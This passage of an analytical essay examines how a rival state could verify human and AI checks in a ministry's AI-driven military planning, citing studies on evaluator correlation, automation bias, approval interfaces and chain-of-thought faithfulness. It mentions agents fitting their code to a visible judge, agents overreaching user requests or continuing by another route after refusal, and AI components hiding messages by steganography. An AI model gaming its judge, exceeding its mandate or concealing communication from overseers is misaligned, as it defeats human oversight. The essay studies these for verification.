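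Shared failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs closest together on this measure and 0.086 among those furthest apart. It barely changed when the pairs were sorted by how much their answers differed in meaning (0.141 at one end and 0.139 at the other). After controlling for meaning and the models' ability, the rank correlation between distance and shared failure was −0.22, and it was negative on all ten sets of questions. This is a modest association in one group of models, and even the pairs furthest apart failed together more often than chance would predict. But it suggests that an inspector shouldn't judge two evaluators' independence by whether their reports differ in content.

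Agreement between evaluators is also weak evidence that they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with models from Anthropic's Claude family on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of them wrong. Where GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. The sample is small, and one comparison, with only 12 shared errors, did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

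### Whether more critics catch more flaws

A ministry worried about its legality evaluator might ask 15 models and take the majority view. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests this method. The majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

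Drexler wants varied critics because any one of them might expose a deception. His argument doesn't depend on majority voting, which ignores a minority that is right. The working evaluator from the previous section misses 10% of the plans that break the criteria. Suppose a second evaluator has the same error rates and either one can reject a plan. If their errors are independent, the pair misses only 1% of the plans that break the criteria. If the second evaluator also misses 60% of the plans the first one misses, the pair misses 6%, and if it is an exact copy, 10%.

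The independent pair would also wrongly reject 19% of acceptable plans, up from 10%. Its sensitivity, S, would stay at 0.8 (0.99 − 0.19). A neighbour worried about an attack should still prefer the pair, because the ministry has 60 plans to choose from and can do without a few good ones.

The ministry's three evaluators can't make up for one another's failures, because they do different jobs. If the escalation evaluator misses the danger in a plan, neither the cost evaluator nor the legality evaluator is checking for it. Tieman and Markou borrow a distinction from ecology between functional diversity, which broadens what a group can do, and response diversity, in which members with the same job react differently to a disturbance, so that one can make up for another's failure. The ministry's evaluators have only functional diversity, so they provide one line of defence against escalation rather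 than three.

Critics that only rank finished plans also have little influence over what the plans contain. One commenter on Drexler's essay calculated that choosing one proposal out of four billion conveys only four bytes about what the chooser wants, while a proposal for an advanced task would contain kilobytes. Choosing one plan out of 60 conveys less than a byte. The commenter suggested repeated feedback instead. The ministry's evaluators would have more influence if proposers had to answer their criticisms in a new draft.

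### Evaluators that judge their own work

A model judging several answers may favour its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls this self-preference bias and cites earlier studies of how the bias relates to a model's ability to recognise its own text. If the bias were strong, a ministry that used the same model to propose and evaluate plans would get overly favourable evaluations.

More recent work suggests that researchers had overestimated the bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that some early tests never checked whether the judge's own answer was better, and argues that a judge's uncertainty about the right verdict can look like self-preference. The study measured that uncertainty using comparisons that included none of the judge's own answers. In reproductions of four well-known studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference,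 and half the experiments lost statistical significance after the correction.

Some bias seems to remain. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studies judges that score answers against a list of criteria, much as the ministry's evaluators do. For nine judges, it compares their own output with other models' output that they found equally familiar, using a ratio that is above 1 when judges favour themselves. Among the most familiar texts, the ratio was 1.48 on a programming test and 1.03 on a health test. The figures for less familiar texts are unreliable because few of those texts were the judges' own output. On both tests, self-preference grew with answer length, which is a concern for an evaluator reading long operational plans.

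Self-preference may not change which plan wins, because if one model wrote all 60 plans, a judge that favours its own work will mark them all up. The bias would matter if the ministry required a minimum score, or if a naval officer's plan had to compete with 60 that were more familiar to the evaluator.

Shared mistakes are probably a greater danger to the ministry than a model's preference for its own plans. Kim and colleagues had one model judge others, using its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. An escalation evaluator weaker than its proposer might therefore reject some of the best plans and approve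 plans containing mistakes it would make itself.

### Keeping the judge out of the proposer's reach

Even when the same model fills several roles, a host can separate what each role sees and controls. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Autonomy Belongs* with EvoTrias, a system in which an AI agent repeatedly rewrites a program and the system builds on the versions that score well. They distinguish three decisions: where to search next, what to write, and how good the result is. Testing code judges the results, not a language model, so the findings concern access and control, not blind spots that a proposer and evaluator might share.

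One experiment varied only who directed the search. In one version, a separate part of the system chose which earlier programs to build on and which lessons to record, while in the other, the agent that wrote the programs made those choices. The model, instructions, judge and budget were the same, and each version ran three times on two tasks. On a circle-packing puzzle, where both scores were close to the best known, the separated version scored 2.634 and the merged one 2.625. On a signal-filtering task, the scores were 0.760 and 0.639. The merged version also processed 19–28% more text per run, largely because its agent kept rereading a growing history. A ministry that claims it merged the roles to save computing time would have to explain why its case is different.

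In another experiment, they let the agents read the judge's code, including its fixed test cases. They compared EvoTrias with CORAL, an existing system whose agents direct their own search, running one agent or four. They then scored the finished filtering programs on the original tests and on new kinds of signal.

| System | Original tests, judge visible | Original tests, judge hidden | New signals, judge visible | New signals, judge hidden |
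|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | 0.793 | 0.664 | 0.705 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | 0.789 | 0.708 | 0.711 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | 0.803 | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.741 |

Seeing how the judge scored programs raised scores on the original tests by 0.093 on average, but by only 0.009 on the new signals. Ai and colleagues attribute much of the gain to programs that fitted the visible cases instead of the task. CORAL with one agent kept a gain of 0.066 on the new signals, so seeing the scoring method probably also helped it understand what was wanted.

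At the ministry, proposers should know the criteria, since those who don't know that plans are judged on escalation will waste everyone's time. They shouldn't see the evaluator's exact prompt or the cases the ministry uses to test it. If proposers learn from every plan that passes, they will learn what the evaluator misses as well as how to avoid escalation.

EvoTrias uses three safeguards to keep the judge private. Its prompts forbid agents to look at the judge, the judge runs on a separate service where possible, and software blocks attempts to open the judge's files. The prompts are the easiest for a host to show a visitor, but an inspector should ask to see the other two, because they still work if an agent ignores its instructions.

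### What a rival could ask for

**Evidence of separate training** would be records of who trained the proposer and each evaluator, when, and on what data. Good records would rule out the possibility that they are all one model given different prompts. They wouldn't show that the models make different mistakes, as the Google and Writer pair illustrates.

The neighbour could also apply Tieman and Markou's method, which needs only each model's answers to ordinary questions, so the host would not have to reveal weights or plans. A short distance between proposer and evaluator would be a warning that they may not be independent. A long distance would be only mildly reassuring, because the method compares whole configurations, including prompts and settings, and a host might make one model look like two by changing its instructions. The neighbour would also have to confirm that the tested models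 are the ones the ministry runs.

A communication log would show which components exchanged messages, when, and how much they sent. The timing could be revealing even if the neighbour couldn't read the messages. If, in most months, the escalation evaluator gets a message from the planning staff shortly before it reverses a verdict, the neighbour has found a channel that the declared structure leaves out.

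The content of the messages may be harder to use. Drexler would let the models that generate and test proposals exchange information in forms that people may be unable to interpret, because natural language is too limited for design work. A host could then hand over complete logs that the neighbour couldn't read. Systems might also hide messages in ordinary-looking text (steganography), and Drexler regards how to train against this as an open question. Logs would miss any channel that nobody thought to record.

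A third party, perhaps a developer in a neutral country, could supply an evaluator to score the same plans as the host's. Suppose the host's evaluator passes 40 of the 60 plans and the outside one objects to 15 of those. The neighbour then has 15 cases to ask about, and several objections to the same kind of plan would suggest that the host's evaluator has a blind spot or a lenient prompt. The neighbour would learn less from complete agreement, especially if both evaluators came from leading developers, whose models tend to make the same mistakes. Before relying on the outside evaluator, the neighbour should test how often the two evaluators fail on the same plans.

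An evaluator supplied by the rival would have the opposed objective that Drexler recommends, and it could reflect what the rival would treat as an attack, which the host can only guess. The host would worry that the evaluator might copy its plans or reject every useful one. It could therefore run the evaluator on a sealed machine that accepts a plan and returns only a score, much as EvoTrias's judge does, and treat the score as advice. The rival would keep the evaluator's prompt private so that the host's proposers couldn't write plans to fit it.

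Neither side's secrets would be safe for long. If the neighbour scored 60 plans a month, the host would have 720 measurements of what the neighbour will tolerate after a year, and an aggressive host could use them to choose plans that stop just short of provoking a response. The neighbour could reduce this risk by waiting until the officials had chosen a plan and scoring only that one. The neighbour would then learn each month how dangerous the ministry's choice looked by its own standards, and the host would get only 12 measurements a year.

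## Whether the human selectors choose or only approve

After the evaluators score the 60 plans, the ministry's five officials are responsible for selecting one, a step Drexler reserves for people. The record lists one selected plan a month, and it would look the same whether the officials compared the plans themselves or signed whichever one the evaluators ranked first.

Officials leave a signature whether they choose a plan or only approve one. An official who chooses compares the plans and would have picked a different one if she had judged them differently, while an official who only approves says yes or no to a plan that a colleague or a program has already picked.

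More authority for the evaluators means somewhat less for the officials. In the earlier example, the working evaluator had an authority of 0.9 because the officials nearly always followed its verdicts. If the officials also adopted the top-ranked plan every month, the evaluators would in effect choose the plans and the officials would only approve them. The neighbour would probably prefer officials who rarely override an objection to a dangerous plan but often turn down plans that no evaluator objected to.

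### How officials stop choosing

Officials can lose their authority without anyone intending it. Suppose there are 60 plans and each takes two hours to read properly. Reading them all would take an official 120 hours, most of a working month, so she reads the evaluators' summaries and the five best plans. She now depends on whoever or whatever wrote the summaries. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern repeats a warning by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to people, or present it as attractively as possible.

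Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. The neighbour has more reason to fear omission, because if no evaluator mentions that a patrol route passes its submarine base, the officials probably won't notice. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, described in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), covered aviation, medicine and military settings and traced automation bias to the way people divide limited attention.

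The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites one experiment in which people under time pressure relied on it more and another in which they relied on it less. A slow ministry may therefore be no more careful than a hurried one.

Blame can have the same effect even on an official who reads everything. Suppose she would take 1 unit of blame for signing the top plan if it went wrong, because people would mostly blame the software, and 4 units for overruling a sound plan, because she made that decision alone. If p is the probability she gives to the plan being a mistake, overruling it reduces her expected blame only when p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × 4, which means p is above 80%. To protect herself, she would sign a plan she was 70% sure was a mistake.

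Some evidence from medicine suggests that people can be blamed more for rejecting an AI system's advice than for accepting it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard care, participants held the doctor less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the doctor's liability. It is unknown whether ministers judge officials as jurors judge doctors, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect the strength of automation bias.

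In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that put a person in charge of checking an algorithm. He concluded that people mostly cannot do this checking, and that the policies then lend legitimacy to faulty systems. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. More recent experiments provide some of that evidence. Some study people taking advice, and others study people approving actions, which is a different task.

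### Taking advice

In the advice experiments, a person has to form a judgement and an AI system offers one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong, so that participants could not sensibly leave the answers to it. Participants could always decline to answer.

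In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask for AI advice declined 6%. In an experiment that also measured confidence, people with access to AI got 10% of the questions right, against 28% for people without it, but their average confidence was 76, against 30. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, those with access did a little better, asking for advice less often and getting 17% right. In the last experiment, the advice appeared whether or not anyone wanted it, as a ranking would at the ministry. With money at stake, people shown the advice answered "I don't know" 7% of the time, compared with 39% for people who had no AI.

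Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied an AI adviser's accuracy. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure removed the effect.

The ministry's officials can say "I don't know" by sending all 60 plans back because nobody understands the situation in the strait well enough to act. A rival would value that answer highly in a crisis, but officials who have a confident ranking in front of them may seldom give it. The experiments, though, used trivia that participants couldn't check, with ten cents at stake. Officials deciding about war have far more at stake, and they can check with a naval officer.

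*Trusting the Tool* reviews research on two remedies for over-reliance. People rely less on wrong advice if they have to make their own decision before they see it. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone, but otherwise they can increase it. An evaluator that attaches three pages of fluent explanation to every score could therefore make the officials more likely to accept its scores.

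### Approving actions

In the approval experiments, the system has already decided what to do and asks a person for permission. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what reviewers need to see. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the breach only by connecting the request with the earlier copying.

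Eighty volunteers, divided among four displays, each judged six harmful and six harmless requests. The last column below is the sensitivity S from the earlier section, the share of harmful requests rejected minus the share of harmless ones rejected.

| What the reviewer saw | Median time | Harmful requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 16 seconds | 45% | 8% | 0.37 |
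| The exact details of the action | 23 seconds | 57% | 10% | 0.47 |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 39 seconds | 68% | 13% | 0.55 |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 33 seconds | 76% | 14% | 0.62 |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, but this is uncertain because the study was small and the estimated range included no effect. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. Even with the best display, reviewers let through about a quarter of the harmful requests.

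The invoice problem could easily arise at the ministry. The March plan is to repair a pier, the April plan is to move fuel to it, and the May plan is to send landing craft there to exercise. The officials approve each plan on its own merits, and by June they have approved the preparations for taking the islets without considering the plans together. In the experiment, spelling out the consequence made no difference when the breach depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either of the two fullest displays.

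The number of requests a person reviews also matters, at least over long sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers using the company's programming agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was justifying a product change. The testers' own files were also not at risk, so people protecting something they cared about would probably do better.

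*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who ruled on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions. In another group, an automated reviewer handled the safest actions and passed ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked 53.9%, so cutting the number of requests did not help in such a short session. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since many participants were evidently happy for the assistant to call the airport without being asked.

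A third group set standing rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions referred to them, and blocked only about 40% overall. Yan recruited some of this group later, so the comparison is not fully random. Yan's results suggest that a flat rule against landing on the neighbour's territory would protect it better than a promise that officials will consider every landing, although a rival might assume that a human decision in each case is the strongest safeguard a host can offer.

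The ministry's officials both choose and approve. When they choose a plan, the evaluators' ranking is only advice, but it can distort their judgement even if they have a week to think. When the systems carrying out a plan ask permission to change a route or a schedule, the officials are approving, and they need fewer and clearer requests. Anthropic's figures suggest that people treat the two situations differently: users of its agent approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. That is encouraging for an open agency, whose selectors decide on plans. However, programmers usually know what they want built and lose little by asking for another draft, which may not be true of officials.

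### Targets in the Iran war

The closest military case is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform that the American company Palantir supplies to the US military. *AI at War* (Newsmax, 2026) describes a Pentagon official showing how it turns an observed threat into a list of options for a commander, which resembles the proposer's role. US forces used it in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

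A Central Command spokesman said the AI tools only "assist human experts in a rigorous process" (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that there is very little time to review each target and that meaningful human control is becoming harder to ensure. Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

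An outsider cannot settle this disagreement from the strike counts without knowing how many people decided, and when. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many officers work in parallel, and they may have approved much of the first day's list weeks before. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) describes an ambition to make a thousand decisions an hour about whether an object is friend or foe. At that rate, one person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, while 50 people dividing the work would have three minutes.

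In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* interviewed intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers were anonymous, and the Israeli army replied that its analysts examine every target independently.

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor writes that media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon has not released its own findings. If the account of ignored warnings is right, somebody in the process had the information to object but lacked the authority to stop the strike. AI need not have been the main cause. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and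 killed 290 people with no AI involved. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, more than in whether a person or a machine decides.

### Whether competition removes the human

Gwern argues that systems that act on their own will displace systems that only advise, partly because a slow human step limits the speed of the whole process. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving everything else can never make those decisions more than twice as fast.

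The ministry would gain more speed by removing the officials as the rest of the system got faster. Suppose its monthly cycle takes 30 days, five of which are the officials' deliberations. Removing the officials would make the cycle only 1.2 times as fast. But if better AI cut the other 25 days to one, removing them would shorten the cycle from six days to one, making it six times as fast.

Gwern also argues that a system able to act learns better because it can choose what to find out. A proposer that could send a drone to look at the coast would write better plans than one that only read old files. He adds that an agent can refrain from acting, so it should always do at least as well as an adviser. But this is a claim about performance, and an owner may reasonably accept slightly worse plans to keep control over ships and missiles.

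Gwern's most telling example is chess played by teams of people and computers. For some years people won by picking among the moves that several programs suggested, which is nearly the selector's job. Around 2007 the human picks began to cause more defeats, some through errors as trivial as a slip of the mouse. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings. Gwern also sees signs that operational pressure is turning the people who oversee American drones into rubber stamps.

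Drexler meant his model for large undertakings, not fast, narrow tasks. In large undertakings, he expects that merging planning, decision, execution and audit into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks and simplify nothing. Such undertakings also involve people who have to answer for the outcome. Chess players agree that the aim is to win, but a government has to decide how much risk of war a shipping lane is worth, and a better planner cannot settle that for it. Officials could write that preference into the goal prompt once and then leave, but they would have to foresee the cases in which they would change their minds.

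This suggests a rough division for states. Defending a ship against a missile, or a network against an intrusion, leaves no time for a human to choose, so Gwern's argument applies. Buying a fleet, negotiating a border or deciding to start a war normally takes months, so removing the officials would save little useful time. Targeting during a campaign lies between the two, and the human role there seems to be shrinking. Crises are the worrying case for Drexler's argument, because a slow decision can become a fast one overnight. If the neighbour's ships put to sea, the ministry may have six hours to make a choice that usually takes five days.

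Evidence from AI agents in 2026 supports both men. From 14 August, Anthropic made automated checks the default for most new sessions of its programming agent, so that people no longer approve each step, though many users had already stopped doing so. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents working on users' files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. Yet people still review plans, and Anthropic still recommends that they check high-stakes changes themselves. Companies have started by removing the human from single steps, where Drexler's model never placed much weight on choice, and it is unclear whether they will go further.

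### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). France, Britain and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, in a paper for a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

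The 2024 statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the advice behind it. Under that wording, a president given ten minutes, an AI system's assessment that missiles were on the way and a recommended response would still control the decision. The American position is broader. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes it as keeping a human "in the loop" for both informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. However, a person in the loop might still do no more than approve a recommendation.

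A rival also learns little about intentions from the statement, because an aggressive leader has as much reason as a restrained one to keep software from launching his missiles. The statement is hard to audit too, because no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 and so there is no record of how officials choose. The ministry, by contrast, makes a decision about the strait every month.

In Bessent's version, the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 extends the idea to conventional forces by requiring a human to be "involved" in any major military operation. It therefore covers decisions made often enough to leave evidence. But involvement is a weaker standard than control, and Central Command would presumably argue that its Iran campaign met it. Iran was not reassured. O'Connor quotes its ambassador telling the Security Council that month that the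 war was a case of AI as "an instrument of aggression and conflict escalation".

### Signs of a human who chooses

The neighbour's inspectors could look for four things, and the ministry could stage every one of them.

| Sign | What officials who choose would leave behind | How the ministry could stage it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Hours of work on the plans, and more in difficult months | Leave the files open on five desks |
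| Access to the rejected plans | Requests for plans outside the top few | Have an assistant open all 60 |
| Overruling | Choices from lower in the ranking, with reasons | Pick the second plan when it barely differs from the first |
| Freedom to refuse | Officials who refused a plan and kept their posts | Promote one dissenter before the visit |

Timing is better evidence of a sham than of a real choice. Five signatures within a minute of the ranking's arrival show that nobody read anything, but a week's delay could just be neglect. Longer review is not always better, either. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took less time with the display that led them to reject the most harmful requests than with the full log. An honest ministry may also refuse to show its timings, since the neighbour could learn from them how long it has between provoking an incident and facing a response.

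Access logs become useful when inspectors combine them with interviews. If the log shows that an official opened plan 17, she should be able to explain roughly why it was not chosen. If the inspectors choose which plan to ask about, she would have to rehearse answers about all 708, which is hard to do. The inspectors should also find out who shortened the list before it reached her.

Asking officials whether they feel in control is a nearly useless way to find out whether they are, even if they answer honestly. Yan's participants reported a high degree of control under all three arrangements, including the one in which they blocked the least.

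The officials make only 12 choices a year, so the record of overruling is thin. If they depart from the top-ranked plan one time in ten, there is still a 28% chance (0.9 to the power of 12) that a year will pass with no departure. They may also have little reason to overrule if the evaluators are good or the planners already know what the officials will accept. The inspectors can learn more from individual overrulings than from how often they happen. A choice based on something the evaluators could not have known, such as a private message from the neighbour's foreign minister, is hard to explain as ceremony. The inspectors should also check that each refusal held, since one practitioner interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests and it carried on by another method.

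*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system for Brazil's armed forces that requires human approval. It proposes measuring how often people override the system and how long approval takes, and counts both as the "human-oversight cost". A rival would want to see these measurements. But if a ministry's managers treat them as costs, they will try to reduce them, so inspectors should ask whether anyone has a target for either.

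Freedom to refuse is the hardest sign to judge from documents. With only five officials, one who lost her post after refusing a plan may have been incompetent, and the absence of any punishment isn't evidence of freedom if nobody has ever refused. The rules for inquiries are a better guide. If the ministry investigates failures only when somebody overruled the ranking, officials learn to follow the ranking. Investigating failed plans in the same way, whoever favoured them, removes much of the asymmetry that led an official who was 70% sure of danger to sign anyway.

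The most useful record would come from having each official write down a preferred plan before seeing the ranking, which also reduces over-reliance on it. Suppose that over two years the officials' first preferences differ from the top-ranked plan in 20 months out of 24. If they still adopt the top-ranked plan every time, they have opinions but the ranking determines the outcome. If their own preference prevails in eight of those months, they are choosing at least some of the time. Since nobody can read all 60 plans first, the officials could compare six drawn at random. The ministry could still cheat by showing them the ranking the night before, so the inspectors would want to draw the six plans themselves and stay in the room until all five officials had written their answers.

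## Testing an evaluator's authority with planted plans and altered verdicts

The ministry could have arranged in advance everything the neighbour has looked at so far. Inspectors learn more if someone changes one thing in the process and they see whether the decision changes too. The table lists four such tests, ordered from the least to the most interference the ministry would have to accept.

| Test | What happens | What it estimates |
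|---|---|---|
| Reading decision records | Inspectors compare past verdicts with past decisions | How often the two agree |
| Replaying past cases | Inspectors rerun old months on a copy of the AI systems, changing details | The evaluators' sensitivity, S |
| Planting flawed plans | Somebody slips plans with known flaws into the real process | How often the whole chain stops a bad plan |
| Altering verdicts | Somebody reverses or removes a verdict before the officials see it | The evaluators' authority, A |

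(S is how well an evaluator tells bad plans from good ones, and A is how much its verdict changes what the ministry adopts.)

### Why records cannot separate authority from agreement

Suppose the records cover 100 plans that reached the officials for signature, and half of them broke the criteria. The escalation evaluator rejected 90% of the bad plans and 10% of the good ones. The officials never opened its reports, but they have the same standards and rejected the same percentages of each.

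The evaluator approved 50 plans, of which 45 were good and five were bad, and the officials adopted about 41 of them (82%). It rejected another 50, of which the officials adopted about nine (18%). The verdicts had no effect on adoption, despite the gap of 64 percentage points. Officials who had no views of their own and relied heavily on the evaluator could have produced the same totals.

The inspectors could do better by sorting the plans into good and bad themselves. In this example they would find that the officials adopted 10% of the bad plans whatever the evaluator had concluded. But that only works if the inspectors know everything the officials knew, including what they heard by telephone. Accidents can also provide a little evidence. If a software fault left 20 plans without a verdict in March, and the officials stopped as many bad plans as usual, they probably don't need the evaluator.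 But inspectors can't count on finding many such faults.

Researchers who study written reasoning in AI systems face the same difficulty. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) examines systems that turn images and instructions into decisions about movement. Comparing models trained with and without written reasoning can't show whether the reasoning causes the decisions, because the same training may produce both. The researchers therefore replaced only the reasoning and kept the images, instructions and model weights the same, so any change in the decision had to come from the text.

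### Interfering with a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers have studied for several years whether that text produces the answer or only accompanies it, which is very close to the neighbour's question about the evaluators' reports.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, then cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, had a model reword the text, or replaced all of it with dots.

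In one question, 30% of a population owned at least one television, and 24% of those owned four or more. The model had to calculate the share of the population that owned at least four, which is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found that this wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The reasoning clearly had some effect on the answer to this question.

The complete reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Dots in place of reasoning did not improve accuracy, so the benefit did not come from extra computing time alone. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which counts against the idea that the model's choice of words carried hidden useful information.

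Two other results are useful to an inspector. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, more often than those of the large one, perhaps because the large model could often reach the same answer without reasoning. Low authority at the ministry might likewise mean that the officials are good at their jobs. On a set of logic questions, reasoning strongly influenced the answers but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. The strict but uninformed evaluator described earlier also had a strong influence but brought little improvement.

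Researchers still use these methods. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports results for all four kinds of interference, and *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) blanks out the reasoning or alters it to imply the opposite answer.

Chen and colleagues (2025), among others, used a different test, in which the researcher adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The researcher then looks at the cases where the model switches to A, and counts the reasoning as unfaithful if it never mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reproduced the test on three fairly small models. For every hint, the test classed at least 80% of these cases as unfaithful.

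They then tested whether the reasoning in those cases had affected the answer by replacing it with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of those cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so reasoning that leaves out one influence may still have shaped the decision. When the models had 16 attempts, one had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, but the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was hidden in the formatting.

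The neighbour could borrow the hint test directly. Somebody attaches a note to a plan saying that the minister likes it, and the inspectors check whether the escalation evaluator becomes more lenient and whether its report mentions the note. Inspectors who read only the report could miss the minister's influence.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step of reasoning contributes to a model's answer, calling those that contribute almost nothing "decorative". They change the numbers in one step slightly, make the model answer at once, and measure how far its confidence in its original answer moves. They run this test twice, with the earlier steps intact to see whether the step is necessary, and with the earlier steps altered to see whether it is sufficient. The score is the average size of the two effects. If changing a step moves the model's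 confidence from 0.90 to 0.89 with the earlier steps intact and from 0.60 to 0.20 with them altered, the score is (0.01 + 0.40) ÷ 2, or about 0.2.

On a set of mathematics problems, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large model, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy. Some of the decorative steps were checks. In one example, the model checked its work correctly but still gave the wrong answer, which is roughly what the neighbour fears the ministry does.

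Testing a ministry differs from testing a model in several ways, not all of which make the inspector's job harder. Lanham and colleagues could run the model on the same question 100 times from the same starting point, but officials remember earlier tests. The experiments also didn't depend on the model trying to pass, whereas a ministry with a decorative evaluator has every reason to make it look genuine. A decorative evaluator means that a safeguard is missing, while a decorative step of reasoning does little harm if the answer is right. However, people can observe much of the ministry's process in messages, signatures and orders to ships, and Lanham and colleagues had no separate way to find out how the model reached its answers.

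### Replaying past cases on a copy

For a replay, the host copies its AI systems on to separate machines and the inspectors choose a past month to rerun. They can give the escalation evaluator the same plan 100 times, changing one detail each time. If moving a patrol line from 14 nautical miles off the neighbour's coast to 4 does not raise the risk score, the evaluator is a poor judge of escalation risk. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a similar comparison inside a language model, in which the researchers change the prompt but hold the response fixed to isolate the effect of the change.

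AI developers already use replays. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which researchers take real conversations stripped of identifying details, delete the older model's last reply, and have a new model write its own. These conversations resemble the ones the new model will have, and are less likely to look like tests than questions written for the purpose. OpenAI uses the method and can compare the method's forecasts with what the model does after release.

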